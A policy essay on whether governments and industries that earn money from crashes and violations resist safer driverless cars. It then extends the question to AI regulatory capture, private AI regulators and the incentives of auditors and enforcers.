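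Lois Scott, a former chief financial officer of Chicago, told Governing that cities would eventually lose 10% to 15% of their operating revenue, though she was thinking mainly of electric vehicles and shared rides, which would reduce fuel taxes and parking fees. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Autonomous Vehicles May Impact State Revenue* (2019) likewise predicted lower revenue from sales and fuel taxes. Governing thought savings on enforcement would make up for much of the ticket revenue big cities lost, but it was more worried about small places that depend on that revenue.

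The best-known estimate of lost fines is about $6 billion a year for states and municipalities combined, from the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Will AVs Do Away with Traffic Fines and Fees?* (2021). A figure of $7.5 billion also circulates, sometimes dated 2023. That date comes from FenderBender's *How Will AVs Impact Traffic Fines and Fees?* (2023), which reprinted a 2021 interview with the study's author, Selika Josiah Talbott. The $7.5 billion figure appears in a 2021 slide presentation by Talbott, under the same title as the study, which credits it to a website for motorists. The same slides give 112,000 tickets a day at an average of $150, which works out to $6.1 billion a year.

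Even $6.1 billion is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone pays in full. Drivers in Cedar Rapids had paid only about 60% of their camera citations. At that rate, the national total would be $3.7 billion.

Whether states and localities would gain or lose money overall depends on how much they collect in traffic fines. They pay three-sevenths of the public cost of crashes, so their share of Brookings' $10 billion in savings would be about $4.3 billion. If they collect $6.1 billion in fines, they would be $1.8 billion a year worse off. If they collect $3.7 billion, they would gain $0.6 billion. Both results leave out savings on police and courts, which should make the outcome more favorable. Towns that depend on tickets could still lose badly.

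The Mineta Transportation Institute advised states to look for new revenue before the old revenue disappeared. One suggestion was to draft "new violations that take AV features into account." A government that followed this advice could end up creating offences mainly to replace lost income. Talbott also warned that as richer people switched to driverless cars, police might pursue the remaining human drivers harder, who would be the people least able to pay.

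### Robotaxis still get tickets

Waymo's driverless cars regularly get parking tickets in San Francisco, although Talbott told FenderBender that driverless cars operate "strictly and only within the law." The city's parking officers gave Waymo 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The 8,309 tickets since January 2025 cost the company $957,008, or about $115 each.

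Waymo's tickets have increased faster than its fleet. In 2024 it had about 300 cars in San Francisco, which averaged roughly two tickets each that year. In 2026 it has more than 1,200 across the Bay Area, and they are getting San Francisco tickets at a rate of about six per car per year.

This is still very little money for the city. San Francisco issued 1.2 million parking tickets worth almost $119 million in 2024, according to heise online's *Waymo*. Waymo's fines since January 2025 amount to about $620,000 a year, or 0.5% of the 2024 total.

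Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, accuses San Francisco of harassing robotaxi fleets and making "a fortune off them". The tickets do cluster in ways that the city could probably change. Officers wrote 577 of them at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf, where a passenger loading zone might prevent most of them. But half a percent of parking fines is a weak motive, and the city has other reasons to object. Waymo's cars cost transit workers more than two hours of service time in 2024 by parking illegally or colliding with transit vehicles, The Washington Times (2025) reported. (That isn't much over a whole year either.)

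Fines on a fleet are easy to collect but could vanish quickly. Waymo's cars have received 83 parking citations in Austin since 2024, 64 of them involving tow-away zones. The citations total $9,325, and the company has paid most of them. Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, infers that the whole fleet shares one software error. If so, one update could eliminate most of Waymo's fines in Austin, whereas a city has to persuade human drivers one at a time.

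Moving offences, such as speeding or an illegal turn, raise a different problem because many traffic laws are written for cars with drivers. The Washington Times reported in March 2025 that robotaxis in California were immune from tickets for moving violations. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notices carry no fine, so cities earn nothing from them, but the department can consider them when it decides whether to restrict a manufacturer's permit.

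Arizona and Texas took the simpler approach of holding the company behind the car responsible for traffic offences, so police there can write an ordinary ticket. This preserves some fine revenue, but only as long as the software makes mistakes. California's approach is better for safety because it gives police no financial reason to look for mistakes.

### Taxing rides instead

A city can also tax robotaxis whether or not they break the law. San Francisco taxes ride-hailing fares, including those for driverless cars, at 3.25% when the passenger doesn't share the ride. That is 49 cents on a $15 fare, so Waymo's parking fines since January 2025 equal the tax on about two million rides. Waymo probably gives that many rides in the Bay Area in a few months, since roughly 30% of its national fleet is there.

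In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who can tax a new technology has less reason to block it. With such a tax, San Francisco earns more as robotaxis give more rides, even if they never get another ticket. But few of the towns with the most to lose from safer driving have enough passengers to attract robotaxis. They would lose fines from privately owned cars passing through, and a tax on fares wouldn't apply to those cars.

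### Washington, D.C.

Washington is one of the likeliest places to find a government protecting its fine revenue. It budgeted $324 million in traffic fines and fees for 2019, according to Talbott. Governing found that the city earned $502 per resident from cars, close to San Francisco's $512 and far more than most large cities did.

D.C. lawmakers also knew that driverless cars could reduce the city's income from fines. The D.C. Code requires a study of the cars' effects, including their effect on revenue from moving and parking fines. By April 2026 the city's transportation department was well behind schedule on a study of robotaxis that lawmakers were waiting for. Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill to allow robotaxis anyway, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026).

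Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, cited public safety as one of his reasons. According to BillTrack50, his bill would have treated the maker of the driving system as the operator for traffic infractions, so the city could have fined the maker. It would also have taxed commercial driverless cars at 15 cents a mile. On a five-mile, $15 ride, that tax and the city's existing 6% tax on ride-hailing revenue would have totaled about $1.65. After expenses, half of the new money would have gone to public transit. Allen (2026) told the council in *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* that the other half would pay for education and job training for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

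More than 80 people and organizations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July. Most of the support came from industry, business advocates and community groups, while labor unions, ride-hailing drivers and some advocacy groups led the opposition, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Opponents talked about safety and Washington, D.C.'s roughly 35,000 gig workers. Drivers said robotaxis would make it much harder to provide for their families, Velazquez (2026) reported. In *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections* (2026), the Sierra Club objected that robotaxis would add traffic by driving around empty and drawing riders away from transit.

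Allen tried to win over the drivers with a revised bill on November 9. It would have given them the right to organize and bargain collectively, and limited each company to 200 cars (Rogers 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). His own committee voted it down three days later (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

Lost fines probably don't explain the defeat. If one company ran 200 cars for 50,000 miles each per year, they would drive ten million miles, far too few to noticeably reduce $324 million in fines. The mileage tax on those miles would have raised $1.5 million. A council member who cared only about the budget had no strong reason to vote either way.

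Wages are a better explanation. If those 35,000 gig workers averaged just $10,000 a year from driving, their income would total $350 million, more than the city budgeted for traffic fines. The training money, half of $1.5 million, came to about $21 per worker. Collective bargaining could have been worth much more, but only to people who still had work, and a later council could have raised the 200-car cap. The winners can't credibly promise to keep compensating the losers, which is the problem Munger identified in Tullock's trap.

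The bill's supporters were also lukewarm. Industry witnesses had complained about the mileage tax, the limit on fleet size and a temporary ban on paid rides, and the revision tightened the fleet limit. Waymo had stepped up its lobbying that year, but by November the bill would have allowed it only a small fleet and charged it high fees. The organized winners in Stigler's theory don't help a bill much if a compromise leaves them little to gain.

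### Congress, New York, Boston and California

The main federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let a manufacturer put driverless cars on the road after preparing a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer could certify this itself. The January 2026 draft would have barred states and cities from regulating a vehicle whose safety case was on file with the federal regulator, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Its sponsors had introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021, but none became law.

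A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, with every Democrat opposed. Debbie Dingell of Michigan, one of its two authors, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. Opponents objected mostly to preemption and weak data requirements. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety pointed out that companies wouldn't have to submit their safety cases routinely. The National Governors Association worried about states' authority, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the industry had pushed for the bill "against union resistance."

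Driverless trucks did much better. On May 22, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transportation bill that included the first federal framework for them. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) lists several protections for workers. Remote drivers would need a commercial license and have to be in the United States, labor would have seats on the committee that advises on further rules, and grants would pay for training. These terms may have softened the opposition. But the bill also contained $580 billion for roads, bridges and transit, so the vote is weak evidence of support for driverless trucks alone. In June the SELF DRIVE Act still had no bipartisan agreement.

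In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow robotaxi services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month because too few legislators supported it. Transport unions and taxi drivers had campaigned against it. In Boston, city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have required a human safety operator in every commercial driverless car and a study of the effects on jobs. A human operator might prevent some mistakes, but would also remove most of the savings that make a robotaxi worth running. Massachusetts allows only testing of driverless cars, and companies need approval for it (Smith, 2026, *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*).

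California's unions have concentrated on trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. After state regulators wrote rules for such trucks, the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, sued several state agencies in August 2026 (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an op-ed from a free-market think tank, calls the union's new course "obstructionist". The Teamsters are clearly resisting driverless trucks, but truck drivers' wages don't depend on crashes.

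San Francisco's complaints have been about robotaxis' mistakes. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that the city took its concerns to Washington in July 2026, after traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage. The state, not the city, decides whether robotaxis may operate in California, so San Francisco can complain more easily than it can act. If it hopes to gain more control, it has a reason to oppose federal preemption.

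### Who would object if the cars were no safer?

We can separate the motives by imagining a driverless car that crashes and breaks traffic laws exactly as often as a human driver. Ride-hailing drivers would still object because they would still lose work to it, but it would take nothing from a body shop, an injury lawyer or a town that depends on revenue from speeding tickets.

| Opponent | Main argument | What it could lose | Would the loss remain if the cars were no safer? |
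|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and their unions | Lost livelihoods, safety | Wages, members | Yes |
| Taxi owners | Unfair competition | Fares, the value of permits | Yes |
| Trial lawyers | Victims need to be able to sue | Fees from injury cases | Mostly no |
| City governments | Congestion, blocked streets, local control | Authority, parking income, some fines | Partly |
| Safety groups | Too little data, weak federal rules | Little direct income | Not applicable |

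Taxi owners fought Uber even though its human drivers crash and get tickets like anyone else. They feared a cheaper competitor, as do the drivers who oppose driverless cars today. Taxi owners would probably fight driverless cars too, even if those cars crashed and got tickets as often as human drivers do.

Trial lawyers fit the theory best. An injury lawyer in the United States commonly takes about a third of what the client recovers, and so earns no fee without an injury. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls trial lawyers the biggest obstacle to the widespread adoption of safer cars. Suppose a firm handles 100 crash cases a year for an average fee of $10,000, and driverless cars prevent 80 of the crashes. The firm's income would fall from $1 million to $200,000 at the same average fee, which would have to rise fivefold to make up the loss. Claims against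 a large manufacturer might be worth more than claims against an ordinary driver, but they take longer and cost more to prove.

In the debates over earlier federal bills, trial lawyers wanted a guarantee that injured people could sue in court instead of having to accept private arbitration. This would protect victims as well as lawyers' fees, and a company that expects lawsuits has more reason to build a safe car. Holding up a bill to get that guarantee still delays the technology, so it counts as resistance to at least part of the reform. But the opposition in Washington came mainly from unions and drivers, and in the House subcommittee it centered on preemption and data.

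Other businesses that make money from crashes have been less hostile to driverless cars than the theory suggests. The main insurance associations support the cars with conditions, and the repair industry's known disputes are mostly about parts and data.

Safety groups are harder to dismiss as self-interested. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the SELF DRIVE Act "deeply flawed". On a strict reading of the Shirky principle, such a group might attract more donations while roads are dangerous. But it asked for stronger rules and better evidence, which would make driverless cars that work safer and keep the rest off the road. Distrust is also reasonable after incidents such as the one in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

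### Automatic braking and the freeway ban

Carmakers have opposed a safety technology more directly than any city has. In 2024 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule, arguing that available technology couldn't reliably meet the standard.

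The cost of meeting the rule and the risk of penalties and recalls explain the lawsuit better than the high profits carmakers earn on parts for crashed cars. Cost also explained their long fight against airbags. Carmakers had already promised to make a less demanding form of automatic braking standard, and the same alliance supports driverless cars, telling Congress in January 2026 that they "will reduce crashes". An industry trying to protect its income from crashes would probably not ask Congress to speed up the technology that could prevent most of them.

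California banned Waymo from driving on freeways in November 2026 for safety reasons, after the cars made specific mistakes. State regulators had approved a large expansion of Waymo's Bay Area service only months earlier, and the company could still carry passengers on city streets after the ban. A state that wanted to protect its income from crashes and tickets would have had little reason to approve the expansion or to limit the ban to freeways.

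### Why cities' silence proves little

Robert Spillar, then Austin's transportation director, came closest to complaining publicly about lost revenue. He told Governing that half of his revenue for certain road improvements depended on parking and might be obsolete in a dozen years. "If all that suddenly disappears, we've got a huge financial issue to deal with," he said of the money from parking and traffic enforcement. But Spillar was preparing Austin for driverless cars, not opposing them, and the city council had passed a resolution making that planning a priority.

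Officials who wanted to protect revenue from fines would be unlikely to say so. Officials who oppose robotaxis can instead cite blocked fire engines and lost jobs, and these concerns may be sincere. In Ferguson, the public learned how far the city had gone to raise money from fines only after federal investigators read its emails. Nobody has published comparable internal emails about driverless cars.

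Cities also have little ticket revenue to lose while robotaxis are so rare, and Waymo's arrival in San Francisco has slightly increased parking fines. The places that depend most on tickets are mostly small towns, where robotaxis don't operate. Where state law determines who may run a driverless car, a town council that objected might not bother to vote on it.

San Francisco and Washington, two of the cities that earned the most from cars per resident in Governing's survey, have both had prominent disputes over robotaxis. Houston earned very little. This is weak support for the theory, because crowded cities with expensive parking also tend to have more transit riders, more ride-hailing drivers and less room for a car that stops in the wrong place, which could also explain the disputes. Much of the money in the survey also came from parking fees and taxes rather than fines. A better test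 would compare cities with similar traffic and labor politics but different dependence on fines, after driverless cars had cut those fines enough for a budget office to notice.

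## What the evidence implies for AI regulation and capture

Two groups might try to shape AI regulation to their advantage. AI developers could weaken rules that cost them money, or use rules to keep out rivals. People paid to deal with AI failures, such as enforcers, auditors, insurers and security firms, could shape the rules so that their work continues. Researchers have studied the developers' influence in some detail. That the second group will come to depend on AI failures for income is still a prediction, based on places like Brookside and Ferguson, which relied on fines for human failures.

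Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes bad rules that no company asked for and good rules that companies lobbied for. By this definition, Meta's campaign to delay identity checks for advertisers was an attempt at capture, and it achieved capture only where it left the public with worse rules.

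### How AI developers influence the rules

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in nine. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials think about and how they see them. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation could cost the United States an AI "arms race" with China. A company can also publish its own safety policy before any law exists, which gives lawmakers something to copy. (Wei and colleagues add that such self-regulation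 can often be beneficial.)

Stigler described industries that wanted regulation, but most of the experts feared that AI companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition. One of them said developers weren't trying to shut out rivals because they had yet to turn AI into a successful business. That reason is much weaker now that AI sales have grown.

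The fight over California's SB 1047 fits the experts' main worry. The bill would have required documentation and reviews from the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the technology industry fought even this limited measure. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

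Industry has more people lobbying for it. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Some have close ties to government. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of the technology industry. He joined the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

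Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. Someone who cares mostly about privacy may see capture in a rule that someone who cares mostly about innovation finds sensible. The counts show which kinds of influence the experts had noticed, not how much that influence changed any law, and the table probably prompted some of their answers.

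Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, according to a summary of the same title by the AI Accountability Lab, the group behind the study. Companies and governments most often justified the conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

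Birhane and colleagues call the problem an emergency but say their study doesn't measure the extent of capture. Reporters write about lobbying when it happens, so articles from those four events should contain plenty of it. Birhane and colleagues also define capture more broadly than Wei and colleagues do. One of their two most common categories covers companies that break existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpret them in contentious ways. Ignoring a copyright law may do a lot of harm, but it doesn't mean the company has captured the lawmakers.

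Companies can use safety work to resist regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use techniques such as encryption and synthetic data, which they present as answers to privacy concerns, to draw attention away from binding law and toward voluntary standards. The argument holds even if the techniques work. A company could make its product safer and then cite the improvement as a reason not to regulate, which would leave the public relying on the company to maintain it.

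### What companies tell regulators in writing

In the United States, a federal agency that proposes a rule must invite and consider public comments. Companies know far more about their own systems than officials do, so they might overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can check. Legal scholars call this "information capture".

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664, mostly by dropping those shorter than two pages and near-copies from organized campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its work against 101 documents they had labelled by hand.

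Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organization's work. About 5% of commenters, 38 in total, made 55% of these self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so the practice isn't limited to industry. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

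Given these results, AI companies are probably not overwhelming agencies with citations. The results are weaker evidence about companies' real advantage, which is information that nobody else has. A developer that knows how often its model fails can leave the figure out, and a count of citations won't reveal the omission. Trade associations also represent many companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Companies may be leaving the detailed legal arguments to them.

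A long list of sources doesn't prove that a writer is impartial, because the sources may all support the writer's own position. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of evidence, but the study didn't examine how the groups used that evidence.

Companies may have most of their influence outside public comments. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also lobby in private, testify to Congress and talk to reporters. A study of public comments could not have found anything like Meta's internal documents.

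### Would private regulators be harder to capture?

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments let private firms do much of the regulating. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every carmaker would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency. One regulator might analyze data from the cars to spot risky driving before it caused a crash.

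Hadfield and Clark argue that a market of private regulators could make the government's job easier. The government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report competitors that cheated. *Both eyes open* (2023) similarly argues that a market with many private regulators is more likely to avoid capture than a public regulator, though its mathematical model doesn't include capture. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.

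Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a single government regulator would give one lobbying target to the lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and many other professionals whose income AI threatens. They could press it for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check AI's work. Their lobbying would resemble the fight that drivers and their unions put up against robotaxis in Washington, D.C.

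Under Ball's plan, developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a private body's safety standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The obvious objection is that a private regulator would live on fees from the companies it was supposed to control. Suppose it has five clients, each paying $4 million a year, and finds a serious problem with one client's system. If it insists on a repair, the client will leave for a more lenient competitor. If it says nothing and the government finds out, it will lose its license and all $20 million a year. Silence pays when:

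chance of being caught < the client's share of total fees

Here the client pays 20% of the fees, so the regulator gains by staying silent unless the government catches more than one such case in five. With 50 equal clients, the government would only need to catch more than one in 50. The penalty also has to last long enough. If a reported client would leave for five years but the government would suspend the license for only one, the regulator would lose $20 million either by reporting the client or by being caught staying silent. Staying silent is then more profitable unless the regulator is certain to be caught.

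Very few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so each would be a large client of its regulator. Hadfield and Clark recognize that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators. They also describe two failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the law shielded them from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work properly before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

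Ball's answer is to make lenient private regulators risky for the developers they certify. If the government revoked a regulator's license, all the developers it had certified would lose their protection from lawsuits, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid careless regulators. But officials could be reluctant to revoke a license, because doing so would punish companies that had done nothing wrong. If one regulator had certified most of the industry, revoking its license might cause more disruption than a government could accept.

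Dickinson would avoid specialized AI regulators and rely on general laws about harm, fraud and contracts, which are harder for one industry to shape. But replacing a regulator with lawsuits could give trial lawyers more to lose if AI becomes safer. Ball notes that, by most estimates, victims receive only about half of the money awarded in injury cases, and the rest goes to lawyers' fees, administration and other costs.

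### Who could come to depend on AI failures

New laws can create new sources of income. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put safety duties on large AI developers, with penalties for breaking them. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Where the penalty money goes, who pays for enforcement and who hires the auditors will determine whether anyone comes to depend on these laws.

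| Body | What brings in the money | Effect if AI systems failed less often |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer that keeps penalties | Each violation it proves | Income falls |
| Regulator that charges developers a fixed fee | The number of developers | Little change |
| Auditor | Each audit, whatever it finds | Little change while the law requires audits |
| Insurer | Premiums based on expected losses | Profit rises, then the market may shrink |
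| Security firm that cleans up after attacks | Each attack | Income falls |

An enforcer that kept its penalties would have a financial stake in violations, as a town with a speed trap does, but penalties on a few large developers would be an unreliable way to pay salaries. Suppose a law covers ten developers, and each has a 10% chance of a $1 million fine in any year. The enforcer would collect $1 million a year on average, but it would collect nothing in about one year in three. Now suppose a law covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. The average is the same, but in 19 years out of 20 the total would be within about $60,000 of it, which is steady enough for an agency to hire staff.

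Laws on the everyday use of AI are therefore more likely to create dependence on fines than laws on its most advanced developers. Ball argues that laws on use, such as one that Colorado passed in 2024, tend to add paperwork without settling what responsible use looks like. Missing paperwork is the sort of minor, easily proved offence that Garoupa and Klerman expected a revenue-seeking government to pursue.

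An auditor gets paid whether or not anything has gone wrong, so its fee isn't revenue from failures. But auditors as a group would depend on the law that requires audits, and lawmakers might relax it if AI systems became reliably safe. Auditors would then have a reason to defend the requirement and perhaps to exaggerate the remaining risk. Each auditor would also want to keep its own clients, so it would have a reason to play down the problems it finds. Together, these interests could produce frequent audits that rarely find anything serious.

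AI developers have already hired outside testers. Hadfield and Clark mention METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behavior, and Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that Anthropic hired to study biological weapons risks. They expect licensing laws to help such groups grow, with money from donors, customers or investors. They welcome this growth because they want far more people working on ways to control AI. But it would also create employees and investors who could lose jobs or money if lawmakers later decided the work was unnecessary, which is how Tullock's trap begins.

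Because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, no auditor can yet depend on them for income. Security firms are harder to predict. A firm that charges for each emergency earns more when attacks increase, while one that sells protection by subscription earns more when its customers stay safe but worried. Many firms could offer both services. Insurers' experience with cars suggests that an industry can depend on risk for decades and still support most measures that reduce it.

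### Remedies and their weaknesses

**Penalties could go to the state's general fund.** The agency would then gain nothing by finding more violations. The state would still benefit, though, and a legislature short of money could press the agency to collect more. The agency might also enforce less, as police in Saskatchewan apparently did where the province kept only part of the fines. Cases against large AI companies would be slow and expensive, so an agency that gained nothing from them might choose easier cases.

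**Lawmakers should cap the share of an AI regulator's budget that comes from penalties.** Missouri's revenue cap still let towns keep some of every extra dollar they collected. For an AI regulator, a cap would mainly limit windfalls. An agency with $10 million of other income and a 20% cap could keep up to $2.5 million in penalties, which is 20% of the resulting $12.5 million. If it won a $12 million case, it would have to give up $9.5 million, so it couldn't hire a large staff on the proceeds and then need another big case to pay them. In quieter years, it would still have a reason to collect penalties until it reached the cap.

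**A fixed budget** would remove the regulator's financial reason to look for violations, but it would let a legislature weaken the law by underfunding the agency. The Federal Aviation Administration's trouble with Boeing is one warning. Ball gives another, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often had support from both parties, but as of 2025 the bureau had too little money and outdated computer systems. A fixed fee on developers would be harder for a legislature to cut, though the regulator might then worry about driving away the companies that paid it.

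Private regulators wouldn't solve this problem. Hadfield and Clark expect AI companies to pay for much of the routine work under their plan, but the government would still need money and technical staff to check the private regulators.

A public body could assign auditors to companies, perhaps at random, and collect the fees, instead of letting companies choose their own. The auditor in the earlier example could then report a problem without losing the client. But Hadfield and Clark rely on companies being free to choose and switch, because they think competition will lead regulators to invent better and cheaper methods. Assigning auditors would weaken that incentive to improve.

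Assigning auditors doesn't remove their other conflicts of interest. Many people who understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it, and Ball points out that some may still have a financial stake in those companies. He suggests making audit staff sell such investments and limiting how many staff come from the industry. But a strict limit could leave the auditors unable to understand what they were auditing.

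Medicare's penalties for readmissions changed what hospitals did, although researchers dispute how much patients gained. Paying or licensing AI regulators by results could work for common failures, such as fraud or car crashes, because there are enough of them to count. It would work less well for rare disasters, because careless regulators would often have clean records too. If a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it has about a 90% chance of a clean record over ten years, compared with about 74% for a careless regulator whose clients have a 3% chance. Anyone whose pay depends on the number of incidents also has a reason not to report them.

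A state that wanted to end an audit requirement could compensate the auditors temporarily, by paying for retraining or by reducing the number of audits over several years. A short, fixed period is easier to promise than permanent support, but the auditors might spend it lobbying to keep the requirement. It would be cheaper to give the requirement an expiry date from the start, so that auditors never come to rely on it. But it might expire while the audits are still needed, and the AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby against renewal.

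These remedies mostly address dependence on failures and do much less about developers' influence. To limit that influence, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, research funding from outside industry, and stronger rules on transparency and ethics. But a former congressional staffer told them that offices with technical experts are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts' advice may be good, but companies have helped pay for some of their positions.

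### The case for fines and fees

It's reasonable to charge companies for the oversight their products make necessary. Ball, who is skeptical of central regulation, thinks it unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole cost of policing crimes committed with AI. Large penalties can also change behavior quickly, as Taiwan's did with Meta. A government that never imposed penalties for fear of depending on them would avoid that dependence but leave the public worse off.

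A problem can be real even if some people earn their living from it, as firefighters do from fires. To show that an AI auditor is protecting its income, a critic needs evidence that the auditor supported a worse rule because it paid more. Showing that a rule matches what a group wanted isn't enough. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for this point about industry, and it applies equally to industry's critics.

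Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some, particularly those from companies that would benefit from weaker rules. They also warn that calling AI policy "captured" while lawmakers are still debating it can be premature or counterproductive.

The free-market R Street Institute describes AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in an old theory about regulation. In the theory's standard example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their illegal sales. The comparison implies that safety advocates are sincere, but also makes it easy to dismiss a safety rule because somebody might profit from it, even though somebody profits from almost every rule.

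Automated testing could eventually provide a fairer test of auditors' motives. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to use AI to monitor other AI systems. If a cheap automated check found dangerous faults as well as an expensive human audit does, an auditor who cared mainly about safety should welcome it. An auditor who demanded that the law still require human audits would need to explain what the automated check had missed.
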